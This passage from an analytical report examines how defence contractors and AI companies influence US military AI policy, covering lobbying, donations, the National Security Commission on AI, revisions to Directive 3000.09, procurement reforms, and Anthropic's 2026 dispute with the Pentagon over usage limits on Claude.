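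Groups that want stricter rules have less money. Truthout reports that most organisations concerned with AI governance spend in the low six figures or less. The largest it names, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, spent $1.8 million in 2025. That is more than Shield AI spent, but it covered all of the group's civil rights work. The groups Truthout lists work mainly on harms inside the United States, such as biased algorithms. Very few lobbyists in Washington represent foreign civilians whom a targeting system might misidentify, and those civilians cannot vote in American elections.

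### Gifts and election spending

Some contractors also fund projects that matter personally to the president. Seven, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Amazon, have given more than $40 million to Donald Trump's causes, such as a White House ballroom and his 2025 inauguration, according to Mother Jones' *Defense contractors are pouring millions into Donald Trump's vanity projects* (2026). Palantir won more than $1 billion in new government work after donating to the ballroom.

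Mother Jones found no evidence that any company received a contract in explicit exchange for a gift, and Palantir denies ever discussing such an exchange. The timing is weak evidence of one, because Palantir's government sales were already growing quickly. William Hartung, who studies the arms industry at the Quincy Institute, a think tank critical of American military policy, claims only that the money gives donors a chance to make their case. That seems likely, and it would still give them an advantage over companies and charities that can't afford to donate.

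Election spending by the AI industry is larger, but less of it concerns the military. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates. Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026) puts its funds at $125 million, much of it from Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in Anduril, was another founding backer. By February 2026 the committee's affiliates had spent more than $5.1 million on federal races. One of the candidates they opposed was Alex Bores, a New York legislator and former Palantir employee who had co-sponsored a state law on AI safety. By late September, AI interest groups had put tens of millions of dollars into the elections (Terpstra, *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, 2026).

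Defence contractors gave $7.7 million to campaigns in the same election cycle, according to PaidForPolitics' *Defense*, a compilation of election filings. They favoured members of the committees that write the Pentagon's budget. This money relates much more directly to decisions about weapons than Leading the Future's spending, which is aimed mainly at civilian AI rules.

Both kinds of spending can make lawmakers more willing to listen or more afraid to disagree. Neither is good evidence that a lawmaker has changed a military rule, since donors tend to support politicians who already agree with them. AI companies also spend against each other. Anthropic has given $20 million to a group that supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. Anthropic also lobbies on defence. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists Pentagon purchasing among the topics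 the company disclosed.

### Executives in office and in uniform

A company has less need to persuade an official who used to work for it. Michael Obadal, a retired Army officer, was a senior director at Anduril when Trump nominated him as under secretary of the Army, the service's second-highest civilian post. The Senate confirmed him in September 2025. He had agreed to leave the company and, unless he received a waiver, to stay out of matters that would directly affect its finances. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to his plan to keep his Anduril stock.

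Such an agreement, called a recusal, covers some decisions much better than others, because federal ethics rules apply to a "particular matter", such as a contract, a dispute or a rule for one identifiable group of companies, but generally not to broad policies that affect many different interests. An official who owns Anduril shares would have to step aside when the Army chose between Anduril's drone and a rival's. The same official could probably still help write a policy on how quickly the Army buys equipment in general, the subject on which Anduril's executives have the strongest views.

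In June 2025 the Army made four other executives lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit, Detachment 201, without asking them to leave their companies. They were Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI. Each was to serve about 120 hours a year and advise the Army on technology.

The Army defends the detachment by saying that it needs expertise it can't easily hire, because few senior engineers would give up their jobs for a government salary. It also promised that the four wouldn't work on projects involving their employers or share information that could enrich them. These limits deal with the most obvious danger, that an executive might steer a contract. But Sankar can advise the Army that slow purchasing loses wars without mentioning Palantir. If the Army agrees, Palantir benefits along with every other company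 that sells finished software.

Investors can also influence who gets government jobs. Trae Stephens worked on the Pentagon part of Trump's first transition in 2016, shortly before he cofounded Anduril. After the 2024 election Marc Andreessen, a founder of Andreessen Horowitz, said he was spending about half his time at Trump's home in Florida, and The Washington Post reported he was helping to recruit officials. An appointee who already thinks delay is the main danger will act on that belief without being lobbied. Influence over appointments could be the most effective kind of access, but it is the hardest to study, because the conversations are private and the president might have chosen the same person anyway.

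The older companies have relied on hiring former officials for decades. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 14 large contractors employed 1,718 former senior or purchasing officials from the Pentagon in 2019. In Britain, an adviser left the Ministry of Defence in August 2023 and joined Helsing that November. But Prospect's *The defence industry's revolving door* (2026) found no evidence that anyone broke the rules.

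Governments have good reason to let people move from industry into government. A former drone engineer may spot a supplier's exaggerated claims faster than a career official would, and barring everyone with industry experience would leave the Army more dependent on what its suppliers told it. Public records show who moved and when, but not whether Obadal would have held different views if he had never worked for Anduril.

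### The National Security Commission on AI

Advisory bodies leave better records because they publish their recommendations. The most important American example is the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018 to advise on how the country should develop AI for its security. Congressional committee leaders from both parties chose twelve of its fifteen members, and the secretaries of defence and commerce chose the other three.

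Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission. His deputy was Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence who sat on the board of Raytheon, a prime contractor. The members included Safra Catz, the chief executive of Oracle, Andy Jassy, who then ran Amazon's cloud business, and senior AI specialists from Microsoft and Google. Two others had led In-Q-Tel, the intelligence fund that backed Palantir early on. The rest came mostly from research and government. None of the fifteen represented a humanitarian or arms control organisation.

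The commission's final report, in March 2021, opened with a warning that America was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era. The commission urged the armed forces to be ready for AI-enabled warfare by 2025. An official document had therefore presented delay as a risk more than three years before Sankar published his eighteen theses.

The commissioners also opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons. They argued that armed forces could lawfully use properly designed and tested autonomous weapons if a human commander or operator had authorised their use, and that existing Pentagon procedures could ensure these conditions were met. They doubted that anyone could verify a ban and expected Russia and China to ignore one. Work went further at a public meeting that January, saying there was a moral imperative to at least explore whether autonomous weapons would make fewer mistakes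 than people.

A ban on autonomous weapons would be very hard to verify, because an inspector can count missiles but can't tell by looking at a Patriot battery whether its operators have switched it to automatic fire. Such a ban could still discourage governments that care about their reputation, and the difficulty of verifying it is not a reason to trust the Pentagon's own procedures. The commissioners did consider the risks of using autonomous systems. They warned that these systems could escalate a conflict by accident, asked for more investment in testing, and wanted the United States to declare that only humans may order the use of nuclear weapons and to seek the same promise from Russia and China.

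Congress acted on some of the proposals before the final report was ready. The defence authorisation act that became law in January 2021 placed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center under the deputy secretary of defence and let it award up to $75 million in new contracts a year. The act also set up a task force to plan shared computing resources for AI researchers. All three measures followed ideas in the commission's interim reports. The commission published draft legislation with its recommendations, so anyone can compare its wording with the law.

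This is much stronger evidence of influence than a lobbying total, but it shows that the commission influenced Congress, not that companies controlled the commission. The new laws dealt mainly with organisation, money and research. On autonomous weapons, where the members' interests might have mattered most, the commission endorsed the government's existing position. American diplomats had opposed a ban for years, and the Pentagon had adopted its own policy on such weapons in 2012.

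Critics worried about what the members stood to gain. CNBC reported in 2022 that Schmidt and investment funds connected with him had made dozens of investments in AI companies while he led the commission. His spokesperson said that he had complied with the rules. In December 2022 the Pentagon awarded a cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Someone from each company had served on the commission, but the four were also the obvious candidates, so the award doesn't show that membership helped them.

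The commission's secrecy made the criticism harder to answer. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, had to sue to get access to its records and meetings. A federal judge ruled in 2019 that the commission was subject to the freedom of information law, and in 2020 that it had to open its meetings to the public. Outsiders could then read what the members had discussed, but they still couldn't see most of the members' financial interests, which would have helped them judge whether members stood to gain from their own recommendations.

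### Events, research and public narratives

The commission closed in October 2021, but its work continued with private money. Schmidt founded a think tank, the Special Competitive Studies Project, and hired several of the commission's staff. The think tank publishes proposals on AI and national security and holds a large annual exhibition in Washington, where military officers and officials meet suppliers. Andreessen Horowitz runs the American Dynamism Summit, a conference in Washington where Vice President JD Vance spoke in 2025. Investors and founders started the Hill and Valley Forum in 2023 to bring technology executives together with members of Congress.

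At such events a company's story about lost deterrence can reach people who would never read its manifesto. Valori adds that suppliers fund research as well as writing books and opinion articles. An official may give more weight to a think tank's report than to an advertisement, even if the same company paid for both. Funding can affect which subjects get studied. For example, a company that sells drones has more reason to pay for a study of China's drone factories than for one of mistaken strikes. Funding doesn't make the research wrong, though, and donors often choose institutes that already share their views.

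Like the startups, model providers describe a contest with China, but they frame it as one between democratic and authoritarian uses of AI. Many also speak openly about the dangers of their own products. According to Valori's summary, Blanchard and Bruun think these companies do so to present themselves as the only ones who can contain the dangers, and so as the right people to set the standards, though even sincere warnings can have this effect.

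The evidence that narratives influence governments is the weakest of all. Officials and executives increasingly use the same phrases about speed and China, but they read the same news and intelligence, and officials may have used the phrases first. A company clearly gets attention by publishing a manifesto. To show that the manifesto also influenced official wording, a researcher would have to trace a phrase through dated drafts of a government document, and governments seldom release those.

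Institutes that warn about industry influence also invite companies to their meetings. Palantir and OpenAI attended an expert workshop on military AI at SIPRI in February 2025, along with governments and the International Committee of the Red Cross. In September 2026 SIPRI held a closed two-day meeting on how states and companies can work together to keep military AI lawful. Engineers may admit more about their products' faults in private, but outsiders cannot check who suggested what.

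Chalfant (2026), in *Debatable*, collected opinions on how much influence AI companies should have over regulation in general. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank whose donors include defence contractors, said that governments know so little about AI that they often don't know what to ask, and that rules written without the industry's expertise would fail and could do harm. Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, which monitors corporate influence on government, replied that officials should collect as much information as they can from companies but shouldn't let them write the rules. Both want officials to hear what companies know, but Hauser's distinction between providing information and writing rules is difficult to apply in a meeting, where the same engineer may offer both facts and opinions.

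### Lawsuits and contract terms

Palantir got its clearest result in court. The US Army planned to pay a contractor to develop a new system for combining intelligence from many sources. Palantir already sold software that it believed could do the job, but the Army's terms excluded finished commercial products. Palantir sued in 2016. A 1994 law requires agencies to find out whether a commercial product could meet their needs before they pay to develop a new one, and the judge ruled that the Army had failed to do this properly. An appeals court agreed in 2018. The next year the Army chose Palantir for a contract that could be worth more than $800 million.

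Palantir clearly affected the outcome of this case, because the court stopped the Army's original plan at the company's request. The ruling also required the Army to establish that existing products were unsuitable before it could pay to develop another. This favours any startup with a product ready to sell. But Congress had passed the rule nine years before Palantir existed, to stop the government from paying to develop things it could buy. The judge had no reason to consider how often the software might misidentify someone, so the case changed how the Army had to treat commercial products but not what it counted as a safe one.

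Suppliers can also put conditions in their contracts, such as limits on how a customer may use an AI model. These conditions bind only the two parties, but Blanchard and Bruun think they can affect national rules and, more subtly, international ones. Suppliers have the most influence where the government has no rule of its own, because the contract may then contain the only written definition of acceptable use.

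## Has the Pentagon changed what it treats as a risk?

The Pentagon has had a written rule for autonomous weapons since 2012, several years before Anduril existed. Officials have since revised it, adopted ethical principles for AI and overhauled the way the department buys weapons. They still treat a mistaken attack as a risk, but since late 2025 they have increasingly treated delay as a risk too. In at least one field, defence against drones, an official who refuses a request now has to justify the refusal in writing.

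### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't ban the weapons. According to the Brennan Center for Justice, the Congressional Research Service takes this to mean that humans must be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, so nobody has to approve each shot.

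Three top officials must approve most autonomous weapons before full development begins and again before troops receive them. Weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected are exempt, as are some defensive weapons that work under human supervision.

The table compares the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) with its replacement, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023).

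| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of testing and training | They "will ensure" that weapons function as anticipated | They "will provide sufficient confidence" that weapons do so |
| Unintended engagement | Force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that operators did not mean to target | Force "against" such people or objects |
| What a weapon's design must minimise | The probability "or" consequences of failures | The probability "and" consequences of failures |
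| Emergency waiver | Can set aside the senior review, but not its legal check | Can set aside the senior review, with no stated exception |
| Supervised defensive weapons exempt from review | Those that protect crewed bases and vehicles | Also those that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels |

Critics have concentrated on the first two rows. The Brennan Center objects that the 2023 directive requires "sufficient confidence" without specifying how a weapon's developers should meet that standard. The old wording, "ensure", set a standard that no test could meet, though, because no number of successful trials can guarantee that a weapon will never fail. The 2023 directive's chapter on testing still uses the word, requiring rigorous trials "to ensure" that weapons function as anticipated against an enemy who adapts.

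"Sufficient confidence" is closer to how testers reason, but it means little without numbers. To be 90 per cent confident that a drone picks the wrong target less than 4 per cent of the time, by standard statistics, testers need 57 realistic trials without a mistake. To be 99 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 per cent, they need 459. Either test programme could satisfy the directive. The 2023 version makes the under secretary for research responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", which the 2012 version did not mention, but it doesn't set any thresholds itself.

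The new definition of an unintended engagement could matter more to civilians. Suppose a drone hits the army truck its operator chose, and the blast kills two people at a nearby bus stop. The 2012 wording seems to cover this, because the attack harmed people the operator did not mean to target. Under the 2023 wording, the force was "against" the truck, so the deaths may not count as an unintended engagement. Human rights experts argue that the change could let the military overlook such deaths. The department replied that it had clarified the definition, not narrowed it.

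That reply is plausible, because the old wording, read literally, would cover almost any strike that hurt a bystander, including a lawful one. The new definition still includes civilian damage that goes beyond what the laws of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. But bystanders' deaths now count only above a level that the commander's intent helps to set. A test team that follows the definition has less reason to record harm below that level.

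Other changes made the directive stricter. It now requires technologies that the relevant staff can audit and explain. In an annotated copy of the directive for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), Paul Scharre links this requirement to the spread since 2012 of deep learning systems, whose inner workings are hard to interpret. The wording of the waiver clause is looser, but a separate paragraph still requires the armed services to conduct legal reviews of the weapons they buy.

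Human Rights Watch (2023) concluded that the Department of Defense had revised its policy without radically changing it, and called the result inadequate. The department's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* gives fairly routine reasons for the revision: changes in the world over a decade and the department's requirement to reissue directives periodically.

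Both versions of the directive are meant to prevent attacks on the wrong people or objects, including foreign civilians, and both require the service that wants the weapon to satisfy the reviewers. The acceptable level of harm is vague. The 2023 directive says unintended engagements should be reduced "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and makes clear that this doesn't mean the lowest possible level. The risk of delay is addressed mainly through a waiver, which the deputy secretary of defence can grant in cases of "urgent military need".

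It is hard to know how strictly officials would apply either version. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet had to go through the senior review. Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria in seven years or the department had waived the review. In 2023 the department declined to say whether any weapon had since had to go through it (Breaking Defense, 2023).

Trump ordered another revision of the directive in June 2026, with a deadline of early September and a review every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. Just Security still described the update as pending in late July, and no new version seems to have become public since.

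### The Responsible AI Principles and the vendor worksheets

The Pentagon adopted five principles for AI in February 2020, during Trump's first term. Under them, AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. AGORA, an online archive of AI policies, reproduces the principles in its entry *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). "Equitable" means that the department takes steps to minimise unintended bias. "Traceable" means that its staff understand how a system was developed and how it works, and "governable" means that they can switch it off if it does something unintended.

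All five of the Pentagon's AI principles concern the risks of using AI, and none mentions the risk of adopting it too slowly. The principles aren't legally binding, but the department can write them into directives and contracts, as it did in 2023 when it required AI in autonomous weapons to be consistent with them.

In 2021 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit tried to apply the principles to suppliers by turning them into guidelines and asking companies to fill in worksheets. A company had to explain, for instance, how it would stop someone from manipulating its model and how it would evaluate the system's performance. This put the burden of proof on the supplier, but it could work only if officials could check the answers.

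The unit's own review in 2022 found that contractors tended to leave out sensitive information and sometimes even basic details about how their algorithms worked. The Pentagon lacked "appropriate personnel or tools" to assess their answers, and the reviewers called it "dependent on vendors to self-monitor". In 2025 the unit removed the guidelines from its website, and the Brennan Center could not establish whether anyone still followed them.

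The worksheets had been failing for at least three years before the removal, mostly under an administration that supported them, so the removal is less of a retreat from caution than it looks. The 2022 review is more serious evidence than the removal, because it found that suppliers were in effect judging their own compliance while the official policy was still fully in place.

### The 2024 memorandum and its replacement

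Directive 3000.09 covers weapons, so it doesn't apply to software that only recommends targets. President Joe Biden's administration addressed such software in 2024 with National Security Memorandum 25, or NSM-25. The memorandum prohibited a few uses of AI and classed others, such as tracking a person for military action using only biometric data, as "high impact". For high-impact uses, an agency had to assess the likely effects, test the system and reduce bias.

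The memorandum also had generous exceptions. An agency's chief AI officer could waive the safeguards if they would "create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Each waiver lasted a year, but the officer could renew it indefinitely. Agencies had to keep an inventory of their high-impact uses, but they didn't have to show it to Congress. Biden's officials had therefore already accepted that safeguards could hinder operations too much, but they still required the safeguards unless an officer granted a waiver.

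Trump cancelled and replaced NSM-25 on 5 June 2026. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy that hampered the pace of AI adoption". He ordered agencies to remove unnecessary barriers and give their staff the most advanced models "without delay". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes this as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption.

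The new memorandum also changes whose harm gets the most attention. It discusses the safety of American troops and the privacy and free speech of American citizens at some length, but mentions foreign civilians mainly as people AI could protect, through "precise operations that minimize harm to civilians". Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, makes the same argument about precision. The memorandum doesn't mention that AI might lead troops to attack civilians by mistake.

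The new policy adds suppliers as a source of risk. Trump criticised dependence on single vendors and told agencies to ensure that no company could disable or degrade an AI system that troops rely on. He also ordered agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, which is relevant to the dispute over suppliers' limits on military use.

The memorandum still requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and it gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing them. They had 90 days to write a new policy on how agencies govern AI in national security systems, along with a classified annex. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses the memorandum's promises about constitutional rights and privacy as lip service. How much protection has been lost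 depends largely on the new policy. The practical change could be small if the policy requires impact assessments for targeting software, but otherwise an agency will no longer need a waiver to skip them.

### "Accept more risk"

In November 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an overhaul of the system for buying weapons, calling the existing system "unacceptably slow". The overhaul's aim, as quoted by the Brennan Center, is to put purchasing and the defence industry "on a wartime footing with the urgency and mandate to accept more risk". The Brennan Center quotes him alongside Palantir's Shyam Sankar, who had written a year earlier that the West had lost deterrence.

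In defence purchasing, "risk" usually means the chance that a programme will cost too much, arrive late or perform badly. A department can accept more of that risk without endangering civilians by funding five prototypes and expecting three to fail. But if it accepts more risk by shortening the trials of targeting software, it can endanger both soldiers and civilians. Hegseth's phrase covers both cases. It makes speed the priority without specifying which errors the department will tolerate.

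An AI strategy followed in January 2026. Hegseth wants the armed forces to become "AI-first", and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that he has ordered faster but riskier ways of buying advanced technology to achieve this. The Pentagon also insists on using AI models without supplier limits on lawful military uses. In both strategies, Hegseth treats delay as a more urgent danger than error, which he expects the department to tolerate.

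Hegseth made two flexible types of contract the default for buying software. One treats everything bought under it as a commercial product. The other, called an Other Transaction, is exempt from many of the usual rules on competition and oversight. Congress created it as a pilot programme in 1989 to attract partners such as universities. Spending on Other Transactions grew from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024, before Hegseth took office. Most of the money has gone to the established prime contractors, because the legal definition of a "nontraditional" contractor is broad enough to include them.

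### Who has to prove that a price is fair?

The overhaul also aims to reduce the use of a 1962 law, the Truth in Negotiations Act. Congress passed it after contractors, mostly in the defence industry, overcharged the government. When there is too little competition to keep a price down, the act requires the seller in a large contract to certify that its cost data are "accurate, complete and current", and the government can recover money if they aren't.

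Congress has weakened the act over several decades. The law originally applied to contracts above $100,000. In 2025 Congress raised the threshold to $10 million, a hundred times the original figure, though consumer prices had risen only roughly tenfold. Companies that do little business with the military are now exempt, and so are sellers of commercial items. Since the 1990s a military product has counted as commercial if it is "of a type" that civilians use.

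The Pentagon has applied this exemption to licences for Palantir's Maven software and to Anduril's autonomous vessels. Palantir sells similar data analysis to civilian companies, and Anduril says it builds its vessels from off-the-shelf components. But few civilian customers need software that handles classified information or vessels that can carry weapons, so civilian prices are a poor guide to what the Pentagon should pay.

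Critics of the act complain that it deters newcomers by making companies document the costs of training and software development in great detail. The Brennan Center replies that companies already track these costs and can charge the government for the paperwork. It also cites TransDigm, a spare-parts supplier that avoided providing certified data on 95 per cent of its contracts between 2017 and 2019 and made $20.8 million in excess profits.

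The burden of proof on pricing is moving in the same direction, although an unfair price harms taxpayers rather than people near the fighting. Sellers once had to show that a price was fair, but buyers increasingly have to check for themselves. The Pentagon would rather rely on "competitive pressures of the market", which makes sense when several companies can do the job, but much less once an army depends on one of them.

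### Fewer testers and less work on civilian harm

A government can also change its approach to risk without rewriting a rule. The Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether major weapons work in realistic conditions. It oversees 268 weapons systems, some of which rely heavily on AI. Hegseth cut the office's staff by half and ended all its contractor support.

Under Directive 3000.09, this office sets standards for realistic trials of autonomous weapons, approves test plans for the largest programmes and judges whether the results justify "sufficient confidence". The wording of these duties has not changed since the cuts, but each remaining employee has about twice as many systems to cover. If the office therefore examines each system less closely, the standard of proof will fall without anyone deciding what the new standard should be.

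According to the Brennan Center, the Pentagon has also hired Scale AI, which sells it large language models, to develop a framework for testing such models for military use. Industry leaders have asked the Pentagon to let "more mature vendors" certify that they have tested their own software sufficiently. The center compares this with American aviation, where the regulator let Boeing inspect parts of its own work before two fatal crashes. Experts believe this arrangement contributed to the design flaws behind the crashes.

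The administration has also cut back the Pentagon's efforts to reduce civilian harm. The department's framework for investigating such harm in combat doesn't address the role of AI in a decision, so if a commander follows a faulty AI recommendation and civilians die, investigators have no specific instruction to examine the software. If they miss the fault, it could cause the same mistake again.

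The evidence is mixed. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets and added material on reducing civilian harm. The document is not public, but NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes it. The doctrine envisages systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it, and warns that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

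The doctrine, an official document about killing, thus makes the argument from delay. But it also acknowledges that relying only on AI "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines, which it doesn't provide. A spokesperson said the revision came from a multi-year process, so at least some of the work probably began before Hegseth's overhaul. The Pentagon also maintains that a human is always involved in critical decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

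The Pentagon wants AI quickly, but officials have been more cautious about software that AI writes. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, rules that took effect in September 2026 treat such code as unverified. A human must review and approve any AI-generated change that affects safety or security, and the development team remains fully responsible for the result.

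### Delay as an operational risk

The clearest change in how the Pentagon defines risk came in a memorandum that Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026. It concerns equipment for stopping hostile drones, such as jammers and interceptors. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials who approve this equipment must now treat a delay in handling a request as an operational risk.

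Under the memo described in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using counter-drone equipment. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force. If a request goes unanswered for 30 days, the requester must notify Hegseth's office. Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need. A service may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless something important has changed.

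The new memorandum reverses part of the burden of proof. Directive 3000.09 requires the people who want an autonomous weapon to show that it is ready, whereas the memorandum requires an official who wants to withhold a counter-drone system to justify doing so. An official whose career depends on Hegseth's approval may decide that refusing isn't worth the trouble, even when it would be right.

There is a good practical case for the memorandum. Drones already fly over American bases without permission, so commanders can observe the harm from delay now. Repeating an identical safety test mostly wastes time. Officials may grant early approval only when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable. The department also says in its announcement, reprinted by The St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, that nobody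 may break the law or compromise the safety of the public or troops.

The new rules are also narrow. They cover equipment that mainly attacks machines and don't change the policies on when troops may use it. Hegseth reissued the memorandum in November as a "corrected copy", and *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) still describes it as an effort to reform slow approvals. The case for the rules would be much weaker if officials later applied them to software that selects human targets, because a mistaken approval could kill civilians.

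### What the startups had asked for

The next table compares these changes with what startups and their investors had publicly requested. An exact match means that a company had asked for essentially the same thing, and a partial match means that it had asked for something different with a similar aim. The requests come mainly from Anduril's 2022 manifesto, Sankar's writing and testimony, and appeals that the Brennan Center and the Bulletin recorded.

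| Change | Earlier public request | Match | Which came first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New wording in Directive 3000.09 (2023) | None known | No match | Not applicable |
| Removal of the vendor guidelines (2025) | None known | No match | Not applicable |
| Commercial and flexible contracts as the default for software | Buy finished commercial products (Palantir's 2016 lawsuit) | Exact | The request, though both the preference for commercial products and the flexible contracts date from before 2000 |
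| "Accept more risk" in purchasing (2025) | More speed and competition (Anduril, Sankar) | Partial | The request |
| Fewer certified prices | Remove rules that "lock out" founders (Andreessen Horowitz) | Partial | The change, which began in the 1990s or earlier |
| Half the staff at the test office | Let mature vendors certify their own tests | Partial | Unclear |
| Less work on civilian harm | None known | No match | Not applicable |
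| Contracts that stop suppliers from disabling AI (2026) | Guarantee continued service by contract (Sankar) | Exact | The request |
| Approval delays as an operational risk (2026) | Treat slow purchasing as a danger (Anduril, Sankar) | Exact | The request |

The Pentagon's changes match the companies' requests most closely on how quickly it buys things and on what terms. No company is known to have requested the changes that bear most directly on mistaken attacks, such as the new definition of an unintended engagement. The companies did not necessarily oppose those changes. They may have made requests in private, and a supplier benefits from a lower standard of proof even if it didn't ask for one.

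Some of Sankar's demands, including a share of the budget for regional commanders, are not among these changes. Complaints about slow purchasing are also older than the startups. On 10 September 2001, two years before Palantir was founded, defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld declared war on the Pentagon's bureaucracy and complained that its rules were driving businesses away. A match between the demands and the changes therefore shows that companies and officials agree, but not that the companies caused the agreement.

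### What Congress has done

Congress has added some scrutiny of autonomous weapons. Since 2025 the Pentagon has had to tell the defence committees whenever it waives the requirements of Directive 3000.09. According to a summary by AGORA, the notice must arrive within 30 days of the waiver and describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and its duration. The same law, part of the defence legislation for fiscal 2026, added provisions on legal reviews to an earlier measure on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

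These notices should help explain why no weapon had gone through the senior review by 2019. If officials rely on waivers, the committees will now find out. But Congress learns of a waiver only after the deputy secretary has granted it, and the requirement does not limit what counts as an urgent need. It also does not apply to weapons that are exempt from the review.

Congress has moved in the same direction as Hegseth on other subjects. It raised the threshold for certified prices in the same year it required the waiver notices. For fiscal 2027, the Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed a new command for robotic and autonomous systems. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the proposal largely mirrors Hegseth's plan for such a command, which he wants in place by October 2027.

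The committee's bill would give the command its own budget line and the authority to run operational tests. This need not lower standards, since the armed services already test weapons they intend to use. But it would make outside checks more important, because a command meant to field autonomous weapons has an obvious reason to want them to pass. The test office that Hegseth has cut in half would do most of those checks.

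The House has no equivalent provision, and the final law may leave the command out. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November and will take over the congressional committees on 3 January 2027. Adam Smith is in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee, and Jack Reed the Senate committee. The Pentagon will then have to send its waiver notices to committees that the president's party no longer controls.

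## What happens when a supplier wants tighter limits than the government?

Most suppliers ask the Pentagon for fewer restrictions, but Anthropic wanted to keep two restrictions of its own on how the military could use its AI model, Claude. In early 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, labelled the company a national security risk and began removing Claude from its systems.

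Anthropic is a model provider with mostly civilian customers, and the military has used Claude largely through other companies' platforms, so it is a poor guide to how defence startups such as Anduril or Shield AI would act. But the dispute matters to every supplier because it tested whether a private contract can restrain a military that wants no conditions on the product.

### The two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the relationship developed, relying mostly on undisputed facts. The Defense Department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial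 ones and allowed offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. At the time, the department didn't regard these limits as a security risk.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy then required an "any lawful use" clause in the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

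Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each limit. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but objected that today's most advanced models are not reliable enough to control them and that proper guardrails don't exist yet. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the department on reliability, and that the department hadn't accepted. Better test results could answer much of his objection.

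Testing could not resolve Amodei's objection to surveillance. He conceded that some of the surveillance he feared is legal. For example, the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can combine millions of them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A clause that allows every lawful use would therefore allow some of the surveillance he wanted to prevent.

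### From negotiation to ban

Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged drafts by email for three months. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the leaders' concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses.

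Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the limits. The Act gives the government powers over private production for national defence. Amodei replied publicly that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. The threats do imply conflicting judgements of Claude, but both put pressure on the company to sign.

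On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments that depended on it up to six months to do so. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred any company that does business with the military from all commercial activity with Anthropic, even on civilian work. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next morning Michael, who had written the memo justifying it, emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, saying "I think we are very close here".

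### A contest over what counts as the risk

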